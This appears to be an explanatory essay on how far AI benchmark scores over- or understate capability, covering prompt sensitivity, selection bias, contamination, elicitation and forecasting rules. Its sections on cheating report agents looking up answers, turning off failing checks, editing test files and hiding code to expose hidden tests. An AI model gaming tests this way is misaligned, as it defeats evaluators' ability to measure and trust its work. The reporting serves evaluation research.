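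For each benchmark, they estimated the score that 98% of models with a given amount of original training compute would not exceed. They used this boundary instead of the highest score because a few unusual models could distort a maximum. With z as the logarithm of training compute, the boundary is an S-shaped curve,

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + bz)),

which starts near y₀ and levels off at y₀ + L. At 10²⁴ operations, for example, it gave 54% on the hardest problems from MATH and 42% on GPQA.

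They then fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. If the boundary holds, about 2% of the new models should exceed it. On four of the six benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA, the actual share was within two percentage points of that. Too many new models exceeded the boundary on MATH, especially in the earliest comparison, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

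Each of these comparisons extended only about three months ahead. A longer check used 2,400 other models released between April 2024 and March 2026. The old boundaries still held for most benchmarks. The main exceptions were again on MATH, where the boundary rose mostly among models with the most training compute.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated boundaries for models with 13 billion parameters. On MATH, the boundary rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. Part of both increases may come from more training compute, because developers now train models of a given size on much more text. The larger gain on MATH still fits the earlier results on step-by-step prompting, which raised mathematics scores far more than scores on tests of knowledge.

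These results support using training compute to forecast scores on knowledge tests, at least over a year or two. They provide less support for such forecasts when new methods appear, because the team tested every model with the same standard procedure and didn't include inference compute as a variable. The boundary can stay the same under that procedure even if a better one would raise the same models' scores. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a new kind of training could move the boundary. A forecaster would notice this only when more new models than expected started to exceed it.

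### Paying for ability at each use

A developer pays for training once, but somebody pays for inference every time the model is used. Ord argues that this changes what it means for an AI system to reach some level of ability. If a new model needs 100 times as much inference per task, its developer can run it on only 1% as many tasks at once. The first systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people, so they could exist for some time before they had much effect on the economy.

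A forecast of when AI will be able to do a task needs a price limit. Without one, a single demonstration costing thousands of dollars would count the same as a product that anyone can afford. The date may also differ between users, because those with more money can buy better results.

Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference could then perform like one trained with nearly 10²⁷. This would weaken laws that apply only to models above a certain amount of training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson's figures suggest that the example is optimistic. For tasks whose answers are easy to check, 10,000 times as much inference would be worth about 100 times as much training. For most other tasks, extra inference would stop substituting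 for training much earlier. Ord notes that the gains from many methods level off, but expects laboratories to keep extending the range over which they help.

In a later essay, Ord argued that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by letting them make use of longer reasoning. In reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this, including that each use can be expensive at first. But it estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year, as smaller models improve, models need fewer tokens and hardware gets cheaper.

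In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, or about fivefold at an annual rate. Epoch AI cautions that the trend may slow because very small models may never become good general agents. Benchmarks may also make the trend look faster than it is, since small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on tests than in other uses.

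If costs fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, a hundredfold increase in the cost of a task would be reversed in two to three years. Ord's argument therefore matters most for the newest abilities, which may stay expensive even as older ones become cheap. For each ability, a forecaster can give one date for the first success at any price and another, perhaps a few years later, for when it costs less than paying a person.

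## When does a release-time score overstate what a model can do?

A release-time score is too high when testers report the best of several results, when the model trained on the test questions, or when it got credit without doing the task. The size of the error varies widely. On new versions of existing school math problems, the best models score almost as well as on the originals. In one June 2026 evaluation, a model's estimated time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how the evaluators counted cheating.

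Prompt formatting can raise or lower a score. It leads to overstatement mainly because a developer can try several formats and report the highest score.

### Colons, capitals and synonyms

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts. For example, in a prompt with the labels "Passage:" and "Answer:", they varied the punctuation after the labels, the spacing, the capitalization and the option numbering. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks, using LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 models. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest, for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, was 76. Gaps remained even with larger models, more solved examples or instruction training.

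Prompt format could also change which model scored higher. When one of the two larger LLaMA-2 models beat the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that it would lose by at least two points in another. In about three-quarters of these reversals, both results were statistically significant.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, varied the wording of the instructions instead. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks, checked the results by hand, and added human-written paraphrases for 14 more tasks. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. On one BIG-Bench Hard task, the model T0pp ranked first with one instruction and ninth with another.

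The T0pp example is extreme. Each task had about 175 instructions, or about 15,000 possible pairs, and Mizrahi and colleagues picked the pair whose model rankings differed most. Each instruction was tested on only 100 questions. Across all the instructions for a BIG-Bench Hard task, the rankings agreed moderately or strongly.

### Right answers marked wrong

Many of these swings may come from the grading. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompts on six benchmarks and compared two scoring methods. For multiple-choice questions, the older method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options, much as the first MMLU tests did. In the newer method, the model writes its answer freely and a second model judges whether it matches the correct one.

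On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the older method gave Gemma-2 scores from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of four open models also varied much less between prompts, and the average correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time. On MATH, a program that recognises equivalent expressions gave rankings just as stable, so a judge isn't always necessary.

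A model's average score can stay steady across prompts even when its marks on individual questions change. When people marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, only 52% of the questions got the same mark under all 12 prompts, but the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

Rigid grading mostly errs by marking right answers wrong, so by itself it makes a score too low. But it can make the gain from a new method look too large if the method does little more than get the model to answer in the format the grader accepts.

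### A gain of 42 points, or a loss of two

Kojima and colleagues published an example of this but drew little attention to it. They tested text-davinci-002 with and without "Let's think step by step", using each of two phrases to request the final answer. One phrase named the kind of answer required, such as a number or a letter, and the other was "The answer is". The table gives the scores in per cent.

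| Test | Specific phrase, no steps | Specific phrase, steps | "The answer is", no steps | "The answer is", steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 12.7 | 54.8 | 54.3 | 52.3 |
| Four coin flips | 12.8 | 91.4 | 53.8 | 87.8 |
| GSM8K | 10.4 | 40.7 | 12.5 | 40.5 |
| Date Understanding | 49.3 | 67.5 | 33.6 | 61.8 |

StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The added sentence seems to raise the score by 42 points with the specific phrase, but it lowers the score by two points with the plain phrase. The whole gain therefore came from the format, and even the best score was barely above the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

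The 12.7% score should have raised suspicion, because a model that answers yes or no at random scores four times as high. The program probably couldn't find a yes or no in most of the replies. If the readable replies were right 54% of the time, only about 23% of all replies were readable. The same calculation for the coin flips gives 24%.

The other gains remain when the phrase changes. The coin-flip gain shrinks from 79 points to 34, the GSM8K gain hardly changes, and the Date Understanding gain grows from 18 points to 28. Testing a second answer format takes little effort, and here it would have separated the real gains from the false one. Under-testing base models exaggerated the gains from reinforcement learning in much the same way.

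### Are current models still this sensitive?

The wording of the instructions now seems to matter little for models that reason before they answer. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from past versions of the LSAT, the American law-school entrance exam. The three prompts were a plain request for the answer, a description of an expert instructor with a method to follow, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6% respectively. A score that high can't vary much, but QwQ-32B scored lower, at about 93%, and its results also stayed within a tenth of a point.

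Ku's data also contain a false alarm. On a separate test with only 77 questions, a small model scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% with the three prompts, a statistically significant difference. On the 1,037 questions, it scored 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7%. With eight models to check and few questions, one false alarm is not very surprising.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports less reassuring results, because it altered the questions as well as the instructions. It added typos, extra spaces and stray quotation marks to six multiple-choice benchmarks, and checked that the correct answers stayed the same. The most harmful change to individual words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Paraphrasing lowered Opus's score by at most 0.4 points and GPT-5's by 5.7. A single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, although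 this includes cases where only two models with close scores swapped places.

These are the worst results in each group of changes, so a typical typo does less damage. Romanou and colleagues also asked for only the answer letter and ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which probably made it more fragile than it was in Ku's test. But reasoning may not help much, since in a separate comparison on Opus, chain-of-thought prompting reduced the average loss only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

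Benchmark questions are usually cleaner than the ones users ask, so a score can be accurate for the benchmark and still be somewhat too high as a guide to everyday use.

### The best of twenty prompts

Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts that are all equally good, and the model's true score with each is 80%. On 400 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or two points. Some prompts will look better than others by luck, and the developer reports the best. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the reported score is too high by an average of

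bias = σ × E[max(Z₁, …, Zₙ)],

where σ is the standard error, n is the number of prompts and each Z is a draw from a standard normal distribution. The expected maximum of 20 such draws is 1.87, so the best prompt looks about 3.7 points better than it is. The bias grows slowly. It is 1.1 points for two prompts, 2.3 for five and 5.0 for a hundred.

In practice the errors are correlated, because developers usually try every prompt on the same questions. An unusually easy set of questions raises every prompt's score equally, so it doesn't favour any of them. With a correlation of ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 would halve it to 1.9 points.

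Real prompts also differ in quality. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation τ of four points, and the errors are independent with a standard deviation σ of two points, as before. The highest-scoring of 20 prompts will then appear about 8.4 points better than the average prompt. On average, a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that lead, here 80%, is real. Trying many prompts therefore reveals about 6.7 points of ability that an average prompt would miss, but the reported score is still about 1.7 points too high.

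A developer can avoid overstating a model's score by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. Outsiders can't correct the score unless they know how many prompts the developer tried, which developers seldom disclose. *POSIX* (2024) notes that launch posts and model cards often contain no analysis of prompt sensitivity. *ProSA* (2024), which also studies prompt sensitivity, acknowledges that people could use its findings to write cherry-picked evaluation reports.

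### Choosing which result to announce

Even without luck, a headline score can mislead if it is compared with a score obtained by a different prompting method. In December 2023, Google announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, just above the estimate for human experts. For each question, the model wrote 32 step-by-step answers and submitted the most common one if enough of them agreed, or its greedy answer otherwise. The usual comparison was GPT-4's 86.4%, which came from a prompt with five solved examples and a single answer. Google's technical report gave results for both models under both protocols.

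| Protocol | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 step-by-step answers | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Gemini Ultra led by 2.7 points under one protocol and trailed by 2.7 under the other. The 90.0% was a correct score for a compute-heavy method, but it overstated what a user would get from one ordinary answer. As Mizrahi and colleagues point out, Google also didn't disclose the wording of its instructions, so nobody else could repeat the test exactly.

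A developer can also select among models. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, the top scorer's rating would have been about two standard errors too high. Some variants were presumably better than others, so part of any lead would have been real, but a visitor who saw only the top rating couldn't tell how much.

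### New problems for an old test

A model that has seen the test questions during training will score too high, even if the tester is honest and uses one fixed prompt. The most direct check is to write new questions of the same kind. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) hired people to write a new version of GSM8K, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed a given number of steps. A second person solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. The team then made further checks and removed some problems so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, which left 1,205 problems.

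The new problems closely matched the old ones. People who tried to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones.

The largest drops on the new problems were about eight points. Models from the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size, while the leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. For a model that scores 80%, the difference between the two tests has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance could easily explain a drop of one or two points but not a drop of eight.

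Memorised questions explain only part of the gap. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to drop further, but the correlation was only 0.36, and one of the models with the largest drops gave the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on similar problems, or chose the final version of a model by its benchmark score. Choosing a version this way has the same problem as reporting the best score from twenty prompts.

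The comparison has weaknesses, which Zhang and colleagues mostly acknowledge. The number of steps is a rough measure of difficulty, and the two sets are similar but not identical. If the new problems are slightly easier, as the timed test suggests, the true drops are a little larger than the measured ones. They also found that two models trained before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both sets, but those models solved so few problems that the check had little statistical power.

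Even the models with large drops had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 lost six points and still solved more than half of the new problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop, and its developer probably didn't clean the training data for that model alone. More likely, the model was good enough to solve the problems whether or not it had seen them. Contamination raises a score most when the model couldn't otherwise answer the questions, so leading models' scores may be accurate on GSM8K but still inflated on harder tests.

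### The same problem with different numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates, with variables for the names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. This gave every model 50 scores, each on 100 questions that needed the same reasoning as the originals. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's were about 15 points apart. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the distribution of those 50 scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation, and hypothesised that current models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically.

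The statistics don't support so strong a conclusion. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, used the paper as a case study in the need for better statistical practice. As a rough calculation, suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly. On sets of 100 questions, its scores will average 80%, with a standard error of four points, and the gap between its best and worst scores over 50 sets will average about 18 points. Real questions vary in difficulty, which makes the gap smaller, but gaps of 12 to 15 points are about what an imperfect model should produce.

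The count of 21 models out of 25 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the models all answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to be slightly easier than the generated versions, nearly every model would do better on them, with or without contamination.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reproduces Mirzadeh and colleagues' experiment and tests, for each model, whether the new versions of the questions change the score by more than chance would explain. For models whose scores do change, the paper tries four other prompt formats to see whether the effect disappears. It also tests whether larger numbers in the new versions could explain the change, an explanation Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered and rejected. A drop that disappeared with another format, or that came from harder arithmetic, would be poor evidence that a model can't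 reason.

In another experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues found a much larger effect when they added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Such clauses lowered performance by up to 65%. GSM8K hardly tests whether a model can ignore irrelevant details, so this result doesn't make its scores wrong, but people who took them as a measure of general mathematical reasoning were reading too much into them.

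Ku's LSAT results allow a comparison like GSM1k's for newer models. The new test, which has 77 questions, came out in April 2025, after the training data of all eight models ended. The ten older tests could have been in that data. The six larger models averaged 97.2% on the old tests and 97.4% on the new one. Each question on the new test is worth 1.3 percentage points, so the comparison could miss a small effect from memorisation, but memorised answers don't explain these models' high scores.

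### Passing without doing the task

An agent with tools may be able to look up an answer during the test instead of having memorised it. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, describe how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the logs of its past evaluations for such cases. A language model flagged suspicious runs and people confirmed them. The table gives the share of logs in which cheating produced a successful solution. These figures are minimums because the search may have missed some cases.

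| Test | What the agents did | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Read a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security flaws) | Crashed the server by another route | 4.8% |

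CAISI gives four examples of models that took shortcuts on test tasks. GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough of a hacking puzzle and searched it for text in the format of the answer. On a software task, o3 fetched the repaired code from the project's website. GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular flaw to make a server hang, but instead kept sending the server random data until it stopped responding. o4-mini was asked to fix a bug that made a check fail, but it turned off the check instead.

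Averages over several models can hide an effect on one of them. CAISI found that o4-mini had passed five of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks by gaming the tests, and it found no such cases for the other four models. The 0.2% in the table is therefore an average of about one percentage point on o4-mini's score and zero on the others. Developers often announce new records by margins as small as one point.

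Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. Every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and no guess succeeded. Several models edited the test files on SWE-bench, but this had no effect because the scoring system restores the files before grading. How much cheating inflates a score therefore depends on the test's design as well as the model.

More recent models still try to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model it checked attempted to cheat in some of its hacking tests without being prompted to. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the share of runs with an attempt, successful or not, ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI reads the transcripts before it publishes a capability result, and to its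 knowledge no undetected cheating has raised the scores it reports. It found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often, but warns that they may cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

### Eleven hours or 270?

Evaluators who detect cheating still have to decide how to score it. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

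| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting them as failures, which is METR's standard practice, assumes that the model couldn't have done the work honestly, and nobody knows whether that is true. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for a horizon of this length.

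METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, which makes 270 hours very hard to believe. The 11.3-hour figure could be too low if the model would have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on, or too high if some cheating went undetected. METR also believes that the evaluation's prompts and the exact wording of a task can change how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have produced a usable number.

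## Is a measured score a lower bound on capability?

A measured score is a lower bound on a model's capability only when the ability the test failed to bring out is larger than whatever inflated the score. Readers can seldom tell either amount from a published result. People also use "capability" in several senses, so a score that is a lower bound in one sense can be too high in another.

### The argument for "yes"

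A model that finds a flaw in a program has shown that it can find that flaw, even if later attempts fail. A failed attempt shows only that the model failed with a particular prompt, set of tools and token budget. Another prompt might have worked, but nobody can try them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. Gwern's 2020 maxim that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence summarizes this argument.

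In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude that tests can set lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether a tester has got the best out of a model. They give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (flaws that let an attacker write past the end of a block of memory) in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. Project Naptime later ran the same model inside new software, and it exploited 71% of them with one attempt each and all of them with several.

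The argument is right about failures, but its premise that a high score consists of successes is weaker. A model can earn a mark by remembering the answer, making a lucky guess or turning off the check it had to pass, and such a mark doesn't show that it can do the task. Even genuine successes don't establish a success rate on new problems. A model that solves 280 of 400 problems has shown that it can solve those 280, but not that it would solve 70% of the next 400.

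### What goes into a score

A published score Y, in percentage points, is the sum of four parts:

Y = C + L + B + ε

- C is the clean score, the model's expected score under the same protocol on new questions of the same kind, with honest work and correct grading.
- L is leakage, the credit that comes from memorised answers, looked-up answers or cheating.
- B is selection, the average gain from reporting the best of several results.
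- ε is noise, the luck of the particular questions and samples, which averages zero.

Let U be the number of points that better elicitation would add to the clean score. The best clean score is then C + U, and the published score is a lower bound on it exactly when

L + B + ε ≤ U.

The table gives two invented models with the same published score.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean score (C) | 68 | 58 |
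| Leakage (L) | 1 | 8 |
| Selection (B) | 2 | 3 |
| Noise (ε) | −1 | 1 |
| **Published score (Y)** | **70** | **70** |
| Points the protocol missed (U) | 20 | 5 |
| **Best clean score (C + U)** | **88** | **63** |

The published score is 18 points too low for model A and 7 points too high for model B. Model A's score is slightly inflated, but it is still a lower bound because the inflation is much smaller than the capability the protocol missed. These amounts are realistic, since the largest drops on the rewritten version of GSM8K were about eight points, and step-by-step prompts added almost 40 points to PaLM's score on the original.

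Better elicitation can also inflate a score further, for example when internet access lets a model look up the answers. A score that rises after testers do more work may therefore be less accurate.

The balance has probably shifted since 2022. Models now write out steps without a special prompt, so C already includes the largest gain of that period, and old public tests have had years to leak into training data. U can still be large on long tasks with tight token limits, as the rising curves for cyber tasks suggest.

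### Once, reliably, or at most

The weakest claim about capability is that a model can solve a particular task at least once. One genuine success proves this, so a score made up of genuine successes is a lower bound regardless of noise. If all 280 marks are genuine, the model can solve at least 280 of the 400 problems. But a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts also meets this standard, and on a multiple-choice test some of the marks will be lucky guesses.

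People who want to use a model usually care whether it solves such tasks reliably in ordinary conditions. A score is an estimate of that reliability, and it can be too high or too low. Suppose one model always solves the same 60% of tasks, and another has a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both score 60% on average. If a user picks a task at random and asks each model five times, the first will be right all five times in 60% of cases and the second in 8%.

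Real models also differ in this way, though by less. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models each question from 16 benchmarks ten times. On average, GPT-5-mini's more common result on a question, whether right or wrong, came up 95% of the time, compared with 88% for GLM-4.6. This consistency did not correlate significantly with accuracy, so nobody could have inferred it from the usual score.

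Ordinary use also differs from the test. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model answering 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but real tasks don't come from a standard set. They stress that performance in real use may be much higher, because people can try approaches that the evaluators didn't. It may also be lower, for example when instructions are vague.

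The strongest claim is that no method, known or future, would get more out of the model. A single score is no evidence for this, because a low score fits both a model that lacks the ability and one that needs a different prompt. A thorough search that fails is some evidence. If h is the prior probability that a large hidden gain exists, and d is the probability that the search would have found it, then after a failed search the probability is

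h(1 − d) / (h(1 − d) + 1 − h).

If h is 30% and a quick test that detects 10% of such gains finds none, the probability falls only to 28%. If a search that detects 80% of them finds none, the probability falls to 8%.

Researchers can estimate d by planting a hidden ability in a model, as in the password experiments, and testing which methods recover it. Prompting has recovered such abilities on some tasks and failed on others. The estimate covers only existing methods, and it may not apply to abilities that nobody planted.

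A contributor to the online discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* distinguishes strict guarantees, which would hold even against future elicitation techniques, from probabilistic predictions. A forecaster can make only probabilistic predictions, which in practice means giving a distribution for the best score anyone will get from the model, with a 95% upper bound instead of a guaranteed maximum.

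### Do benchmarks miss 82% of performance?

Fowler and colleagues' paper is subtitled "Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance". The 82% is the reduction in errors when an idealised combination of all 21 models replaces the best single model on each benchmark. The table gives averages over the 16 benchmarks.

| How the answer is chosen | Accuracy | Average reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model, one answer | 82.4% | – |
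| Best model for each question, one answer | 88.8% | 54% |
| Any right answer among 21, one per model | 91.7% | 66% |
| Any right answer among 210, ten per model | 95.2% | 82% |

In the ordinary sense of "performance", the best single models already reached 82.4 of the 95.2 available points, or 87%. The 82% is so large partly because it averages the percentage reductions in errors on each benchmark, and on five of them errors fell to zero. On a test of C++ programming, for example, accuracy rose from 95.1% to 100%, a gain of 4.9 points that counts as a 100% reduction in errors. The overall average error rate fell from 17.6% to 4.8%, a reduction of 73%.

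Nobody can reach this ceiling in practice, because it assumes a free judge that always recognises a right answer. Such a judge would need the answer key or something equally good, and even software tests pass some wrong programs. On GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options, 21 random guesses would include the right letter 99.8% of the time, so the combination's perfect score there means very little. Generating all 210 answers also cost about 55 times as much as one answer from the best model. Fowler and colleagues acknowledge that real judges would make mistakes and cost money, and that the frontier is not itself a deployment strategy.

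The 54% figure doesn't depend on a judge, but it assumes a perfect router, a program that sends each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. A real router has to predict which model that is from the question alone. Even after the models have answered, the best one is hard to identify, because if all 21 had a 50% chance on some question, the luckiest would get about eight out of ten attempts right. Fowler and colleagues' correction for this luck lowers the estimate for perfect routing from 53.6% to 49.1% on BigCodeBench, a programming test, but by only 0.6 points on average over all benchmarks.

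Some of the gain is probably achievable, since a router that picks the right model more often than chance would capture part of it. But the study is mainly about how models differ. If one model solves the questions that another misses, the pair can score higher than either model alone, even if neither has any hidden ability.

### Allowing for what the test missed

Evaluators who look for dangerous abilities worry most about U, because an underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The AI Security Institute's July 2025 protocol is a checklist for elicitation experiments. Researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study, prevent data leakage, fix egregious failures and try every prompting technique that might help. They also report negative results. The institute's reason is to avoid duplicated effort, but these reports also help outsiders judge how thorough a search was.

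The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, recommends splitting a test into three separate sets to keep prompt tuning from inflating the score (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). Evaluators explore with two to five questions, tune on 70–80% of the total, and use the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. This removes most of the selection effect but adds noise. For a model whose true score is 80%, going from 100 questions to the 25 left after a split doubles the standard error from four points to eight. On a test that small, the extra noise may distort the score more than the selection did. The guide says the percentages are a starting point and that a large test needs a smaller share for tuning.

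Some rules for safety testing are designed to produce high scores. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators with several versions of a model or its software should use the highest-performing one. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic reported pass@5 results in some of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. That is sensible if an attacker could try five times and recognise a good answer, but it doesn't measure the model's usual performance.

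The EU's standard depends on who might use the model. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, commits signatories to elicitation that is at least state of the art. At a minimum, it must match the skill of likely misusers and the tools and software the model is likely to have in use. Evaluation teams should also get enough time (at least 20 business days is suggested for most evaluations) and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. Matching the attackers is more realistic than finding the best possible method, but Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations achieve it. A government may have more resources than the evaluators, and anyone who steals the weights can also fine-tune the model.

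Since no search is complete, signatories also commit to a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation. Some developers' policies include a similar allowance. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds" to flag that a model may reach a dangerous level before its next full assessment. One reason it gives for caution is that other people may put much more effort into elicitation than the company puts into assessing risk.

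Nobody knows how large the buffer should be. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold buffer and assigned 1% of compute to elicitation, but the company dropped both figures in October 2024. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), specific methods can become outdated, and the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine the buffer's size. The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance by the same amount as using 5 to 20 times more training compute. If the sixfold buffer were also measured in training compute, one good method could use up all of it.

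Readers also need a threshold to compare a lower bound with. A critic writes in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI's Deep Research solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles, but OpenAI didn't say what score would indicate a dangerous ability. Without that threshold, readers can't tell whether 70% is reassuring or how much hidden ability it would take to change the conclusion.

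### When a published score is a floor

A reader can treat a published score, minus a margin for noise, as a floor if three conditions hold:

- The model could not have seen the questions in training or looked up the answers, or it scored about as well on a new version of the test.
- The evaluators chose the prompt, software and model version without using the questions behind the final score.
- Somebody checked the successful runs for cheating and the accepted answers for grading errors.

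L and B are then close to zero, and what remains is a lower bound on the clean score C. It is also a lower bound on the best clean score, because U can't be negative. For a score of 70% on 400 questions, the standard error is 2.3 points, so subtracting 1.64 standard errors gives a lower bound of about 66%, with 95% confidence.

A measured score is a lower bound on capability for questions like those on the test, with the same tools, feedback and number of attempts. A pass@10 score is a lower bound only for someone who can recognise the right answer among ten attempts.

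If one of the conditions fails, the reader needs either a larger deduction or a specific reason to think U is large. Deducting eight points for possible leakage, the most found on GSM8K, would lower the floor from 66% to 58%, and a harder test might need a larger deduction. Good reasons to expect a large U include a protocol that made the model answer multi-step problems without writing out steps, or one that stopped many runs at the token limit while the model was still making progress.

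## Which score should settle a forecast when a new method raises an old model's result?

For most questions, the best score published by the deadline should settle the forecast, within limits on tools and attempts that the question writer sets at the start. If a new prompt raises an old model's score, the new score counts from the day it is published, not from the day the model was released. Other rules suit other purposes, and a forecast that does well under one rule can do badly under another.

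### Four ways to decide

A forecasting question can count only the score a developer or tester reports when a model comes out. This release-time rule measures how well models do with the methods known at launch. It favours forecasters who expect slow progress, because it ignores later improvements in prompting. Developers can game it, since they usually run the launch tests and choose the prompt and number of attempts, as Google did with Gemini Ultra.

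Under the best-published rule, any method counts if the result is public by the deadline. This measures what the whole field has achieved. The rule favours forecasters who expect fast progress, because a record can only rise. Someone who has bet on "yes" can test a public model in many ways and publish the highest score. A lab can also choose whether to announce a result before the deadline. Minerva was announced on closing day, apparently by coincidence, but a lab could choose such a date deliberately. Insiders may also know the answer while others are still forecasting. One forecaster sat out a question on MMLU after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

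Under the fixed-protocol rule, a named evaluator tests every model in the same way. Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025*, for example, gives the exact prompt for a test of 45 competition problems, including the instruction to work "step by step". The rule makes models easy to compare, but it excludes methods outside the protocol and favours models that suit the prompt and the token budget. A tight budget can make the trend look slower, as it did in AISI's cyber tests.

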